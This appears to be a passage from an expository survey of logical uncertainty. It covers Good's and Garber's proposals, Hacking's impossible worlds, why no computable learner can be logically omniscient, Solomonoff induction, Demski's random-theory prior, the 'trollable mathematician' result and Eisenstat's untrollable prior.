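The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a person's probabilities can change through thought alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". In chess, for example, the rules and the position already determine who would win with perfect play, but the probability a player assigns to winning changes as she works through more variations. On this view, a rational person aims for coherence but does not always achieve it. As Garber reconstructs the proposal, someone who discovers that h implies e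 should set the probability of e given h to 1 and then adjust her other probabilities to restore coherence.

Garber's first objection is that this leaves too much open. Suppose h has probability 0.4 and "h and e" has 0.3. Once we know that h implies e, the two probabilities must be equal, but we could lower h to 0.3, raise "h and e" to 0.4, or raise both to 0.6. The proposal therefore doesn't determine whether h has become more or less likely. It also treats logical learning differently from empirical learning, for which Bayes' rule gives a definite answer. Finally, it does not help with Mercury, because if e is already certain, its probability given h is already 1, and the discovery requires no change.

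In Good's defence, people sometimes have to repair their beliefs without a rule. Garber himself mentions someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 but three heads in a row 1/4, and who has to change something on noticing the conflict. The objections show that Good's proposal is incomplete, but not that its basic idea is wrong. Logical induction, covered in a later section, also lets probabilities change with thinking, and adds a precise standard for how they should change.

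### Implications as atomic sentences

Garber wanted to keep both coherence and Bayes' rule. He argued that Bayesian theory should work less like a scientific robot with a language for everything and more like a pocket calculator, into which we enter only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. For Einstein's problem we enter h, e and a third sentence, "h implies e", which we treat as atomic, or having no internal structure. Coherence then allows it any probability, just as it does for "it will rain tomorrow". To make the sentence behave somewhat like an implication, Garber required that e be true whenever h and "h implies e" are both true. He proved that, even with this requirement, a coherent reasoner can be uncertain about practically every implication.

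In his numerical example, e is certain, while h and "h implies e" each have probability 0.4.

| | h is true | h is false |
|---|---|---|
| h implies e | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h does not imply e | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When we learn that h implies e, we keep only the first row. The probability of h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although e was certain all along. It rises because the implication was more likely if h was true (0.3 out of 0.4) than if h was false (0.1 out of 0.6). Had the implication been more likely if h was false, learning it would have lowered the probability of h. Garber says he found no illuminating general account of when the implication should be more likely if h is true, so his theorem shows that old evidence can support a hypothesis, but not that it should have supported Einstein's.

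Glymour agreed that what matters is discovering a connection between theory and evidence, and at a conference in 1980 he suggested that the history of the Einstein case fits Garber's account. But he thought the important question is what kind of connection counts, and the effect on degrees of belief is the least interesting part. Garber replied that Glymour's own theory of these connections is incomplete without a Bayesian account of how much each one should affect belief. One can connect almost any evidence to almost any theory by choosing suitable extra assumptions, and a Bayesian can explain why most such connections shouldn't change our beliefs.

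Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem and that a classical Bayesian solution exists. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, have proposed versions in which a theory can explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these newer versions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

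For mathematics, the main weakness is that atomic sentences have few connections with one another. Garber's rule doesn't guarantee that "A implies C" is at least as probable as the conjunction of "A implies B" and "B implies C". We could add this and similar requirements, but Garber acknowledges that each one brings back some of the omniscience he wanted to avoid. He doesn't say where to stop adding requirements, or where the initial 0.4 comes from.

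### Coherence over impossible worlds

Hacking's earlier repair keeps the Dutch book argument but changes the cases in which the bettor must avoid a loss. He counts every case that the bettor has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Until the bettor learns the rule about multiples of 9, the fourth row of the envelope table remains one of these cases, and nothing is wrong with the bets. That row is a logically impossible world, but we need no theory of what such worlds are, because a list of truth values for the relevant sentences is enough here.

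One can also say how probabilities should change when a person rules out such a world. Before learning the rule, the envelope bettor divides probability among the four rows in a way that produces the original 0.6 and 0.4. Learning the rule removes the fourth row, and the bettor scales up the rest. If the division was 0.3 for "both", 0.1 for the digit sum alone, 0.3 for neither and 0.3 for the impossible row, the probability of a multiple of 9 falls from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and that of the digit sum rises from 0.4 to about 0.57. Other divisions give other results, but every division that fits the original 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the first probability to 0.5 or less and raises the second to at least 0.5. A bettor whose plan for revising beliefs does not correspond to any such division is open to a Dutch book made up of bets before and after the discovery. Good's proposal gives less guidance,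 since it would also allow the bettor to keep 0.6 for the multiple of 9 and raise the digit sum to match.

Dogramaci objects that the requirement is empty, because for any sentence there could be somebody who has not ruled it out. That doesn't follow, because even if there is no sentence that everyone must be certain of, a person who has worked through a truth table must still be certain of what it shows.

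A more troubling worry is that Hacking's standard seems to reward laziness, since someone who never reasons never rules anything out and so has few ways to be incoherent. Hacking's answer relies on a theorem that Good published in the same year, 1967. It shows that, by a person's own estimate, free information never worsens the expected result of a later decision, and improves it if the information might change the decision. Reasoning isn't free, but a person should do it when the expected gain is greater than the cost. Someone who could calculate a digit of π for 5 cents and win an extra 90 cents on average should calculate it rather than guess. If reasoning cost nothing, the theorem would imply that a person should work out everything that could affect a decision, which recovers much of the appeal of omniscience as an ideal. But estimating the gain and the cost also requires reasoning,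 and for an open conjecture nobody knows how long the search for a proof would take.

Hacking's repair also retains more omniscience than it first appears to. Suppose a person has ruled out every world where A is true and B is false, and every world where B is true and C is false. No remaining world makes A true and C false, so the person must immediately give C at least the probability of A, even if they have never combined the two results. A mathematician who has verified each of a thousand lemmas would have to be certain at once of everything that follows from them together. One can reply that nobody rules out a world without realising it. This is plausible for a single inference, but much less so for a combination of a thousand, because combining known results is a large part of what mathematicians find difficult.

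Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, address the problem of logical omniscience by representing one mind with a family of probability functions, each of which applies under different conditions of choice. A person can then have "A implies B" available in one situation and "B implies C" in another without concluding that A implies C. As the person's attention shifts, further batches of obvious logical information become available. This describes unconnected knowledge well, but someone with all the premises in view can still lack the time to work out what follows. For this reason, *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats limits on processing as a separate explanation.

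Another approach treats apparent logical ignorance as ignorance of what words or other notation mean. In a 2026 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but not that it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so the person lacks knowledge of the Fahrenheit scale. He thinks that some apparent failures of omniscience are of this kind, such as not knowing that a dodecahedron has 12 faces because one doesn't know the word. Robert Stalnaker combined this idea with fragmentation to explain mathematical ignorance in general, but *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) argues that the combination fails. The explanation seems strained for the 87,653rd digit of π, since a person can know what every word in the question means, and even know a method for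 finding the answer, and still have to do the calculation.

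## Why no computable learner can be logically omniscient

A computer can calculate any single digit of π and give the right answer probability 1. But if PA is consistent, no program can compute a probability for every sentence of arithmetic so that the probabilities obey the axioms, however fast the computer is and however long we wait.

### From coherent probabilities to a complete theory

Suppose a program could calculate a probability P(S) for each sentence S to any accuracy we ask for, and that P were coherent, so that every theorem of PA gets probability 1. We could then use the program to write down a completion of PA by going through all the sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and accepting each sentence or its negation.

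1. Before step n, we have accepted n − 1 sentences, whose conjunction C has positive probability. (At the start we have accepted nothing, and the probability is 1.)
2. P(C and Sₙ) + P(C and not Sₙ) = P(C), so at least one of the two probabilities on the left is positive.
3. We calculate both more and more accurately until one of them is clearly above 0, and accept the corresponding sentence.

The procedure waits until one of the two numbers turns out to be positive, which step 2 guarantees will happen. It doesn't have to recognise when P(C and Sₙ) is exactly 0. That may be impossible with any finite calculation, because a result such as "less than a billionth" is compatible with both 0 and a tiny positive number.

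The accepted sentences are together consistent with PA. Any contradiction would follow from finitely many of them, so PA would refute their conjunction and it would have probability 0, but we always follow a branch that keeps positive probability. We also accept every theorem of PA, because its negation has probability 0. The list is therefore a completion of PA, and a program can tell whether any given sentence is on it. Its sentences could serve as the axioms of a consistent formal theory that contains PA and decides every sentence, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory. Mercier and colleagues prove the result this way.

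A shorter proof shows where a computable P goes wrong. Let d be a program that calculates P("d prints 1") to within 1/4, prints 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2, and prints 1 otherwise. (As before, d can refer to its own code.) If d prints 0, PA can verify this, so P("d prints 1") should be 0, but it is at least 1/4. If d prints 1, the probability should be 1, but it is below 3/4. Either way, P is off by at least 1/4 on a finite calculation that PA can check line by line. The failure comes from programs like d, which run P first and so always finish after it, and doesn't depend on sentences that PA leaves open.

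### Probabilities that a program can only approach

A program can approach coherent probabilities, even though no program can compute them. Mercier and colleagues use a standard way of building a completion of PA. We go through the sentences in order and accept each one, unless PA together with the sentences accepted so far refutes it, in which case we accept its negation. No program can decide in general whether a refutation exists, but a program can accept each sentence until it finds a refutation, and then revise its verdicts on that sentence and the later ones. It revises its verdicts on the first n sentences at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so they eventually settle, although nobody can tell when.

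Giving every accepted sentence probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0 is coherent, but a reasoner that does this is already certain about everything and has nothing to learn. Mercier and colleagues therefore add symbols for observations to the language and take a weighted average of several completions that start from different statements about these observations. The resulting probabilities are still limit-computable, and new observations can change them.

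Coherent probabilities are no easier to obtain if we require only estimates that rise towards the right value, a condition between computable and limit-computable. If a program could approach every probability from below, it could approach P(not S) from below, and 1 minus those estimates would approach P(S) from above. The upper and lower bounds on P(S) would converge, so P would be computable. The same argument excludes estimates that only ever fall. In this sense, nothing simpler than limit-computable will do. Limit-computable functions themselves vary in difficulty, and Jockusch and Soare showed in 1972 that some completions of PA are too weak to solve the halting problem.

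Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable probabilities useless in practice, because we never know how far the current estimate is from the limit, or even in which direction. This criticism is fair for their construction, whose early guesses have no merit of their own, but it need not apply to every sequence of guesses. For example, the probabilities of a logical inductor, described in a later section, are computable at every stage and coherent only in the limit, but they have useful properties before then.

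### The price of the Gaifman condition

None of these limit-computable probabilities satisfies the axiom of Gaifman and Snir from the previous section, usually called the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues prove, by building up from simple sentences to complex ones, that any probability satisfying the condition assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. So no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability.

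1. Take a sentence that some number passes a mechanical test. If it is true, PA proves it, and it gets 1. If it is false, PA refutes "one of the first n numbers passes" for every n, so these sentences all get 0, and so does the original sentence, whose probability is their limit by the Gaifman condition.
2. The negations of these sentences are the universal arithmetical statements. Since P(not S) = 1 − P(S), they also get the right values.
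3. Now take a sentence that a universal statement holds for some number. By step 2, all its instances have the right values, so the reasoning of step 1 gives the sentence itself the right value. Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers every sentence of arithmetic.

Their theorem, as printed, gives the probability of "A or B" as the product of P(A) and P(B) when A and B are incompatible. This must be a misprint for the sum, because the proof relies on P(not S) = 1 − P(S).

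The Gaifman condition is easy to adopt without noticing. Mercier and colleagues show that it follows from the other axioms if every possibility under consideration contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The possibilities for a limit-computable P must therefore include interpretations of PA with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. If PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture fails in some interpretation, possibly only at one of these extra numbers.

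### Certainty about every true universal statement

No coherent, limit-computable P can give probability 1 to every true universal arithmetical statement, even if it need not reach the right verdict on more complex sentences. Suppose that some P did, and let the program d consult an imaginary device that answers whether any given program halts. With the device, d can find out when the guesses at P("d prints 1") have settled to within 1/4, and then do the opposite, as before. If a program halts, PA proves that it does, and if it never halts, that is a true universal statement, so P must give probability 1 to every answer from the device. PA proves from these answers what d printed, so P must give that probability 1 as well, and the same contradiction follows.

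One can instead ask for less than full coherence. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this kind of problem at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes an agent whose probability for a true universal statement tends to 1 as it sees more instances. If the agent also meets some plausible coherence conditions, its limiting probabilities for some short true statements of the next level of complexity must be arbitrarily low. These statements have the form "for every number there is another such that...", like the twin prime conjecture. According to a reader's comment on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, the limiting probability for some such statement is exactly 0.

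The result can be proved from two mild conditions on the limiting probabilities. A sentence and its negation must add up to 1, and no general statement may be more probable than one of its instances. Consider a program that makes successive guesses at every probability, and let T be the sentence "for every n, some guess after the nth gives T a probability below 1/n". (Sentences can refer to themselves by much the same trick as programs.)

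Suppose T is false. Then for some n, every guess after the nth gives T a probability of at least 1/n. This is a true universal statement, so its probability tends to 1. It contradicts one instance of T, so the probability of that instance tends to 0. T implies the instance, so the probability of T must also tend to 0, which contradicts the lower bound of 1/n. T is therefore true, and its probability falls below every positive level infinitely often. If the guesses converge, they converge to 0.

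The universal predictor, which does become confident of such statements about computable sequences, escapes the theorem because no program can produce its successive probabilities.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A predictor of bits doesn't have to be coherent over sentences, but it faces a similar conflict. In 1963, Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to develop a formal logic of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, Putnam asked for a method that is computable and eventually detects every computable pattern, and proved that no method can meet both requirements.

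Take any computable predictor. At each step, calculate the probability it gives to a 1. If this is above 1/2, write a 0, and otherwise write a 1. The predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step. But the procedure for writing the sequence is a program, so the sequence is computable. (If we can calculate the probabilities only approximately, accuracy to within 1/10 is enough. The predictor then never gives the next bit more than 0.6.)

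For Laplace's rule, this produces a very simple sequence.

| Seen so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The sequence alternates forever, but Laplace's rule never learns to predict the alternation. We could add "alternating" to its hypotheses, but the improved predictor would have a different diagonal sequence.

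This also proves that M is not computable. If it were, its diagonal sequence would be too, and some program of k bits would print it. The guarantee would then limit M's loss on the whole sequence to k bits, but M would lose at least n bits on the first n terms, which is a contradiction when n > k.

M can be approximated from below, but its predictions cannot. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) contains the first proof of this, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler one. Suppose a program could approach M's probability for the next bit from below.

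1. Consider runs of 1s of every length, and work on them side by side until the rising estimate for another 1 passes 1/2 after one of them. Write that run, followed by a 0.
2. Do the same with runs of 1s added after this 0, and so on without end.

Each search succeeds because the bits written so far, followed by 1s forever, form a computable sequence, and on such a sequence M's probability for a 1 tends to 1. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s. M gives each of these 0s a probability below 1/2 and so loses more than one bit on each, which contradicts the guarantee. Putnam's procedure has to determine at each step which bit is less likely, whereas this one only has to confirm eventually that a 1 is likely, which rising estimates can do.

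Correcting M for stalling programs does not make it easier to compute. Leike and Hutter show that if we redistribute the probability lost to these programs, as Solomonoff did, the prior itself is only limit-computable. If we remove the programs instead, the prior is not even limit-computable on some universal machines. Accepting limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods does not help either. Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's argument, with the help of a halting device, then shows that no limit-computable predictor can match all the others.

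### What a computable learner can learn

Putnam's argument leaves open how much a computable predictor can learn. Zimmermann and Cremers propose a learner that uses an axiom system such as PA to decide how long to wait for each program. When the nth bit arrives, the learner does the following.

1. It derives the first n theorems of the axiom system and picks out those of the form "this program gives an answer for every input".
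2. It runs each of these programs on the input n and takes the largest answer, g(n), as a time limit.
3. It runs all programs of up to n bits until they have printed n bits or used g(n) steps. It discards any program that prints a wrong bit, and suspends any that runs out of time.
4. It predicts with a weighted average of the programs that remain. Shorter programs have more weight, and a program loses half its weight each time it returns from suspension.

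Their result from an earlier section, the generator-predictor theorem, is that this learner succeeds on a sequence if some bound on the running time of a program that prints it is provably computable for every input. From some point on, g(n) is at least as large as the bound, so the learner never suspends that program again and its weight stops shrinking. Rival programs that print a wrong bit drop out. Those that keep running out of time either stay suspended or lose half their weight again and again. (The axioms must be sound, because a false theorem in step 1 could leave the learner waiting forever in step 2.)

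Stronger axioms therefore allow a computer to learn more. RCA₀, a weak axiom system that logicians use to measure the strength of theorems, can prove a function computable for every input only if the function is primitive recursive, meaning that it can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance. The Ackermann function grows faster than any primitive recursive function, but PA can prove it computable for every input. PA cannot do the same for the Goodstein function, which grows faster still. Zimmermann and Cremers conclude that a learner based on PA can learn a sequence whose generation time grows as fast as the Ackermann function, and that a learner based on RCA₀ cannot. Their theorem doesn't establish the claim about RCA₀, because it gives only a sufficient condition for learning.

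Putnam's argument applies to each of these learners. The learner based on PA has a diagonal sequence that it can't learn, so by the theorem PA cannot prove any bound on the time needed to generate that sequence. Ordinary set theory can prove such a bound because it proves that PA is sound. A learner based on set theory will therefore learn the sequence, but it has its own diagonal sequence that it can't learn.

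The problem disappears if the data arrive at a steady pace, so that the time needed to generate n bits grows at most in proportion to n. A time limit of n² is then enough for all sufficiently large n, and this limit is available in RCA₀. Zimmermann and Cremers observe that inserting clock signals gives any computable sequence a steady pace. The pair 00 marks each moment when nothing arrives, and 10 or 11 encodes a bit. For a proof search, this replaces the question of whether the search will ever succeed with whether it has succeeded yet, which a computer can answer by running the search up to that point.

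### M as an ideal to approximate

Solomonoff recommended M as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". On this view, real predictors should come as close to M as their resources allow, much as real reasoners might aim at logical omniscience without reaching it.

The philosopher Sven Neth raised a dilemma for this defence in 2023. M depends on the choice of universal machine, and its supporters reply that this choice doesn't matter in the long run, because the predictions of any two versions converge with probability 1 on data from any computable source. M is also incomputable, and they reply that we can use computable approximations. But the first reply doesn't extend to these approximations, because their predictions need not converge. Each gives probability 0 to its own diagonal sequence, which another may learn perfectly well. On 101010..., Laplace's rule stays near 1/2 forever,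 while the small mixture that includes "alternating" soon becomes almost certain of each bit. Sterkenburg, who also discusses the dilemma, argues that even these count as approximations to M, because any computable predictor does if we choose the universal machine and the time limit to suit it.

A supporter of M can reduce the problem by admitting only learners like those of Zimmermann and Cremers. Any two of these eventually agree on every sequence that both can learn. Even with weak axioms, this includes every sequence that anyone could feasibly generate, so lasting disagreements would concern only sequences that take infeasibly long to produce. This seems a good reply to the worry about endless disagreement, but it gives up universality, and the choice of axioms partly replaces the choice of machine. It also doesn't address the short run, where Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate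 M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

A machine acts on the numbers it can calculate, and those numbers approximate other functions as well as they approximate M. It's therefore hard to see what would make M the machine's real prior and the computable version only an approximation of it.

M is least helpful as a gold standard for predicting which sentences are provable. An earlier section showed that its loss on this task grows far more slowly than that of any computable predictor. A longer time limit may delay when an approximation of M falls behind, but the gap still grows without bound.

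### Which combinations are possible

In the table, "coherent" refers to probabilities over the sentences of PA unless otherwise noted, and "universal" means successful on every computable sequence. All entries assume that PA is consistent.

| Requirements | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computable and coherent | No | It would give a computable completion of PA |
| Computable and coherent, for sentences about addition only | Yes | A program can decide which of them are theorems |
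| Limit-computable and coherent | Yes | A program can approach a completion of PA |
| Limit-computable, coherent and certain of every true universal statement | No | The program d with a halting device |
| Coherent with the Gaifman condition | Only as arithmetical truth | No formula of arithmetic defines it |
| Computable and universal | No | Putnam's diagonal argument |
| Limit-computable and universal | Yes | M |
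| Limit-computable, coherent and universal | Yes | The limit of a logical inductor |

The last row requires a language with an extra symbol for the observed bits, so that the same probabilities cover both the data and arithmetic.

A computable learner can also satisfy the part of coherence that truth tables can check. For example, it can treat every sentence that isn't built from others with "and", "or", "not" or "if" as a separate fair coin toss. A truth table then gives the probability of every compound sentence, such as 1 for "B or not B". Mercier and colleagues suggest, as a possible way forward, requiring only that a reasoner who has learned "A" and "if A then B" be certain of B. The coin-toss probabilities satisfy this. But they give 1 + 1 = 2 a probability of 1/2, so whether such a learner comes to know any arithmetic depends on how its probabilities change as proofs arrive.

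## Treating proofs as evidence

A learner that treats every basic sentence as a coin toss can still improve by Bayes' rule, though it learns arithmetic only from proofs. A computer searches for proofs in PA, and whenever it finds one, the learner conditions on the new theorem as it would on an observation such as rain. A proof of 1 + 1 = 2 raises the probability of that sentence from 1/2 to 1. A proof of "if A then B" rules out every possibility in which A is true and B is false, much as Hacking's bettor rules out an impossible world.

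A prior that treats sentences as independent coin tosses is a poor starting point, because seeing a thousand proved instances of a pattern doesn't help the learner predict the next one. A better prior would correlate sentences before anyone has proved anything about them.

### Building a theory from random sentences

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) constructs such a prior by generating whole theories. A random process writes one sentence after another, choosing each symbol with a fixed probability, so short sentences come up more often. We keep each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept, and continue forever. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in the collection.

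These probabilities are coherent. A logical truth contradicts nothing, so the process eventually draws and keeps it, which gives it probability 1. If A implies B and the process has kept A, it can't keep anything that contradicts B, so it will eventually keep B too, which makes B at least as probable as A. To cover arithmetic, we can put the axioms of PA into the collection before the first draw.

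The previous section implies that no program can compute such a prior, and the obstacle is the test for contradictions. Demski approximates the prior by running the process repeatedly. Each run continues until A or its negation turns up, with a limited time to search for contradictions, and retracts a sentence when the search finds a contradiction. The time limit rises from run to run, and the share of runs that end with A approaches A's probability. If a theorem's proof is too long for the current limit, the theorem's estimated probability depends on how well it fits what the reasoner has accepted, as it would for an unprovable sentence.

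In Demski's prior, checked instances support a general statement, but its probability need not approach 1 as more instances are checked. Let G be "every number passes the test" and Gₙ be "the first n numbers pass". Since G implies Gₙ, the probability of G given Gₙ is P(G)/P(Gₙ). This approaches 1 only if P(Gₙ) converges to P(G), which is the Gaifman condition for G. In this prior P(Gₙ) converges to a higher value, because the process may draw a sentence implying that all the ordinary numbers pass and something beyond them fails. Demski acknowledges this limitation and considers it undesirable in some cases.

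*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther, lists the confirmation of general statements among its requirements for a prior. The paper proves that priors meeting all the requirements exist, and constructs some. But for arithmetic, no program can even approach such a prior, because the prior must satisfy the Gaifman condition. Demski's prior lacks full confirmation, but a program can approach it.

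*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes both Demski's work and Paul Christiano's report *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) in terms of sequences of beliefs that satisfy more and more of the probability axioms as computing time grows. This guarantees coherence in the limit but guarantees little about the beliefs at any particular time.

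A later variant of Demski's prior draws programs that list sentences, and adds a symbol for observed bits. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this variant dominates M and also gives positive probability to the bits spelling out a completion of PA, which has probability 0 under M. The probability is positive because one of the programs lists axioms under which the observed bits record which sentences of arithmetic are true.

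In notes on a workshop, Jeremy Hahn calls Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory of the earlier ones, but finds that it lacks a further property, which the participants had trouble making precise. One worry is that the random draws don't respect known frequencies. Suppose all we know about a property Q is that exactly 90% of the numbers below 10¹⁰⁰ have it. The natural probability for "17 has Q" is then 0.9. But the process is about as likely to draw "17 has Q" as "17 does not have Q", and it will normally draw one of them long before it has kept enough such sentences for the 90% rule to exclude anything. The probability therefore comes out much closer to 1/2.

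### One proved implication

A small example shows how a proof affects other sentences. Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, and let B be the claim that every odd number from 7 up is a sum of three primes. Suppose the process draws only the sentences A, "not A", B and "not B", with equal probability, and checks for contradictions only by truth table. At first, each combination of truth values for A and B has probability 1/4.

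Now somebody proves that A implies B. (Take an odd number from 7 up and subtract 3. The result is an even number from 4 up, so if A is true, it is a sum of two primes.)

| A | B | Before the proof | After conditioning on "if A then B" | After writing down "if A then B" and then drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
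| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 |

Conditioning removes the second row and scales up the rest. The probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because one of the two rows where A is true is gone, and the probability of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The last column comes from accepting the implication first and then drawing sentences from scratch. If the first draw is A, the implication forces B, and if it is "not B", the implication forces "not A". After either of the other two draws, the remaining sentence is equally likely to be true or false. This gives A probability 3/8 and B probability 5/8. The two methods differ by only 1/24 here, but the gap widens when A turns out to have many consequences.

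### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

It can be reasonable to trust a statement less after learning what it implies. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who learns this may come to doubt the axiom.

Demski found that this effect leaves a Bayesian reasoner open to manipulation. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he considers a reasoner whose probabilities are computable, obey truth-table logic, and give every theorem of PA a positive value. Let A be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. A "troll" who shows the reasoner only theorems of PA can push A's probability as low or as high as they like. The proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, goes as follows.

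1. The troll finds a theorem T to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most 1/2 on the assumption that A is true. If there were no such T, a program could separate the theorems from the sentences PA refutes by checking whether their probability given A is above 1/2. A program that does the opposite of what the reasoner predicts, like d in the previous section, makes any such check fail.
2. The troll proves "if A then T", which is a theorem because T is.
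3. The reasoner conditions on it. The possibilities in which A is true and T is false disappear, and they make up at least half of A's probability. The possibilities in which A is false all remain, since an implication with a false premise is true. The odds of A therefore fall by at least half.
4. The new probabilities satisfy the same conditions, so the troll can start again.

If the program can only approximate the probabilities, 1/2 becomes a slightly larger number and the argument still works. Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. After ten rounds the odds are at most 9 to 1,024, a probability below 1%. The troll can then drive A's probability back up by using the same trick on "not A", and can alternate between the two forever.

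The troll has to withhold T itself, because once the reasoner knows T, learning "if A then T" no longer changes the probability of A. A search that lists all theorems would eventually reach T, but Demski shows that a troll who inserts enough new implications into the list can keep the probabilities of some sentences oscillating forever.

The troll can repeat this trick without limit because the theorems of PA jointly have probability 0 under any such prior, for the same reason that M gives the completions of PA probability 0. If A together with all the theorems had positive probability q, the probability of A could never fall below q, whichever theorems the troll chose.

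The troll can also manipulate a reasoner's beliefs about a sentence that PA does settle until a proof arrives, and the reasoner may have to act before then. So the troll is a problem even if our beliefs about sentences PA can't settle don't matter and proofs eventually correct our beliefs about the others.

Another reply is that the reasoner should consider who selected the proofs. If someone shows us only red balls from a pit, we shouldn't conclude that it contains only red balls. Demski had not found a good way to model this, and his follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, suggests that the manipulation works even with theorems too weak to halve A's odds each time. If each implication removes just 1% of A's probability, 69 of them are enough to halve its odds.

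Demski worries less about trolls than about reasoners misleading themselves through the order in which they look for proofs. Mathematicians often study a conjecture by deriving consequences from it, and many theorems begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then...". A reasoner that conditioned on these implications could lose confidence in the hypothesis with each surprising consequence, even if every consequence were a theorem that nobody had yet proved directly.

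### Counting the order of the proofs

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that prevents this. The process draws sentences as in Demski's prior, but rejects a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts the earlier ones, so a program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the draws as the order in which proofs arrive. When the fifth proof arrives, the reasoner conditions on the theorem being the fifth sentence drawn, not only on it being true. The last column of the table applies this method to the first proof.

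Unless the sentences so far contradict A, the next draw could be A. A's probability therefore can't fall below A's weight, the chance of drawing A in a single attempt. For the same reason, it can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not A". In the four-sentence example, A's probability stays between 1/4 and 3/4 until the sentences drawn imply or contradict A.

To compare this with ordinary conditioning, suppose A and "not A" have weight 1/4 each, while a thousand other sentences B₁ to B₁₀₀₀ and their negations share the remaining half equally. Someone then proves that A implies each of B₁ to B₁₀₀₀. If independent coin tosses set the truth values and we condition on these proofs in the ordinary way, one combination with A true remains, against 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with A false, so A's probability is practically 0. With Eisenstat's method, A becomes true if the process draws A first (weight 1/4), and false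 if it first draws "not A" (1/4) or the negation of any B (1/4 in total), so A's probability is about 1/3.

The reasoner's beliefs also converge. For any sentence A, some finite set almost certainly contains every sentence drawn before A or "not A" comes up. Only finitely many combinations of truth values are possible within this set, so proofs eventually stop ruling them out. Later theorems about sentences outside the set then hardly affect the reasoner's belief in A. The limit depends only on which theorems eventually arrive, not on their order. If every theorem of PA eventually arrives, the limit is coherent.

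This protection is weak for most sentences. A reader pointed out in the discussion of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* that no more than 100 sentences can have a floor of 1% or higher, because the weights add up to at most 1. For a long sentence, the floor may be so low and the ceiling so high that a troll can still move the sentence's probability across almost the whole range, though not forever.

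A reasoner with this prior also never learns how the proofs are selected. However many one-sided theorems a troll has shown it, it expects the next one to come from the same fixed distribution. This protects the reasoner from the troll, but also prevents it from learning from experience which kinds of sentence tend to be provable. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the construction to other constraints that a program can check, such as trust in the output of a particular program, but each constraint has to be built in.

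### A simple pattern among unpredictable bits

A Bayesian mixture can also miss a simple pattern that every second bit confirms. Suppose that every even-numbered bit is a 1, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The mixture contains two hypotheses with equal weight. "Pattern" predicts that the even bits are all 1s and treats the odd bits as coin tosses. "Insider" predicts every odd bit correctly but treats the even bits as coin tosses.

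| | Weight of "pattern" | Weight of "insider" | Probability given to the bit that comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each odd bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Before each even bit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

"Insider" gains weight on each odd bit and loses it on the following even bit. The cycle repeats forever, so the mixture never gives a 1 on an even bit a probability above 2/3.

Garrabrant described a worse case in the discussion of cousin_it's retracted proposal. In this case, "insider" also predicts the even bits correctly, except at every fourth one, where it gives 0 a probability of 90%. Over each eight bits, its weight relative to "pattern" doubles on each of the four odd bits and falls by a factor of 10 on one even bit, for a net gain of 60%. Its share of the weight therefore approaches 1, and at every fourth even bit the mixture gives the correct answer a probability of only about 10%. This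 is compatible with the usual guarantee. The gains on the odd bits outweigh the errors on the even ones, so the mixture loses about 3.3 bits on every eight, whereas "pattern" loses 4.

The data don't need to be complicated either. cousin_it gave the example of a mixture of two hypotheses. In one, the even bits are 0s and the odd bits are random, and in the other it is the reverse. On a sequence of all 0s, the statement "all even bits are 0" starts with probability 1/2 and is consistent with every observation, but its probability just alternates between 1/2 and 1/3.

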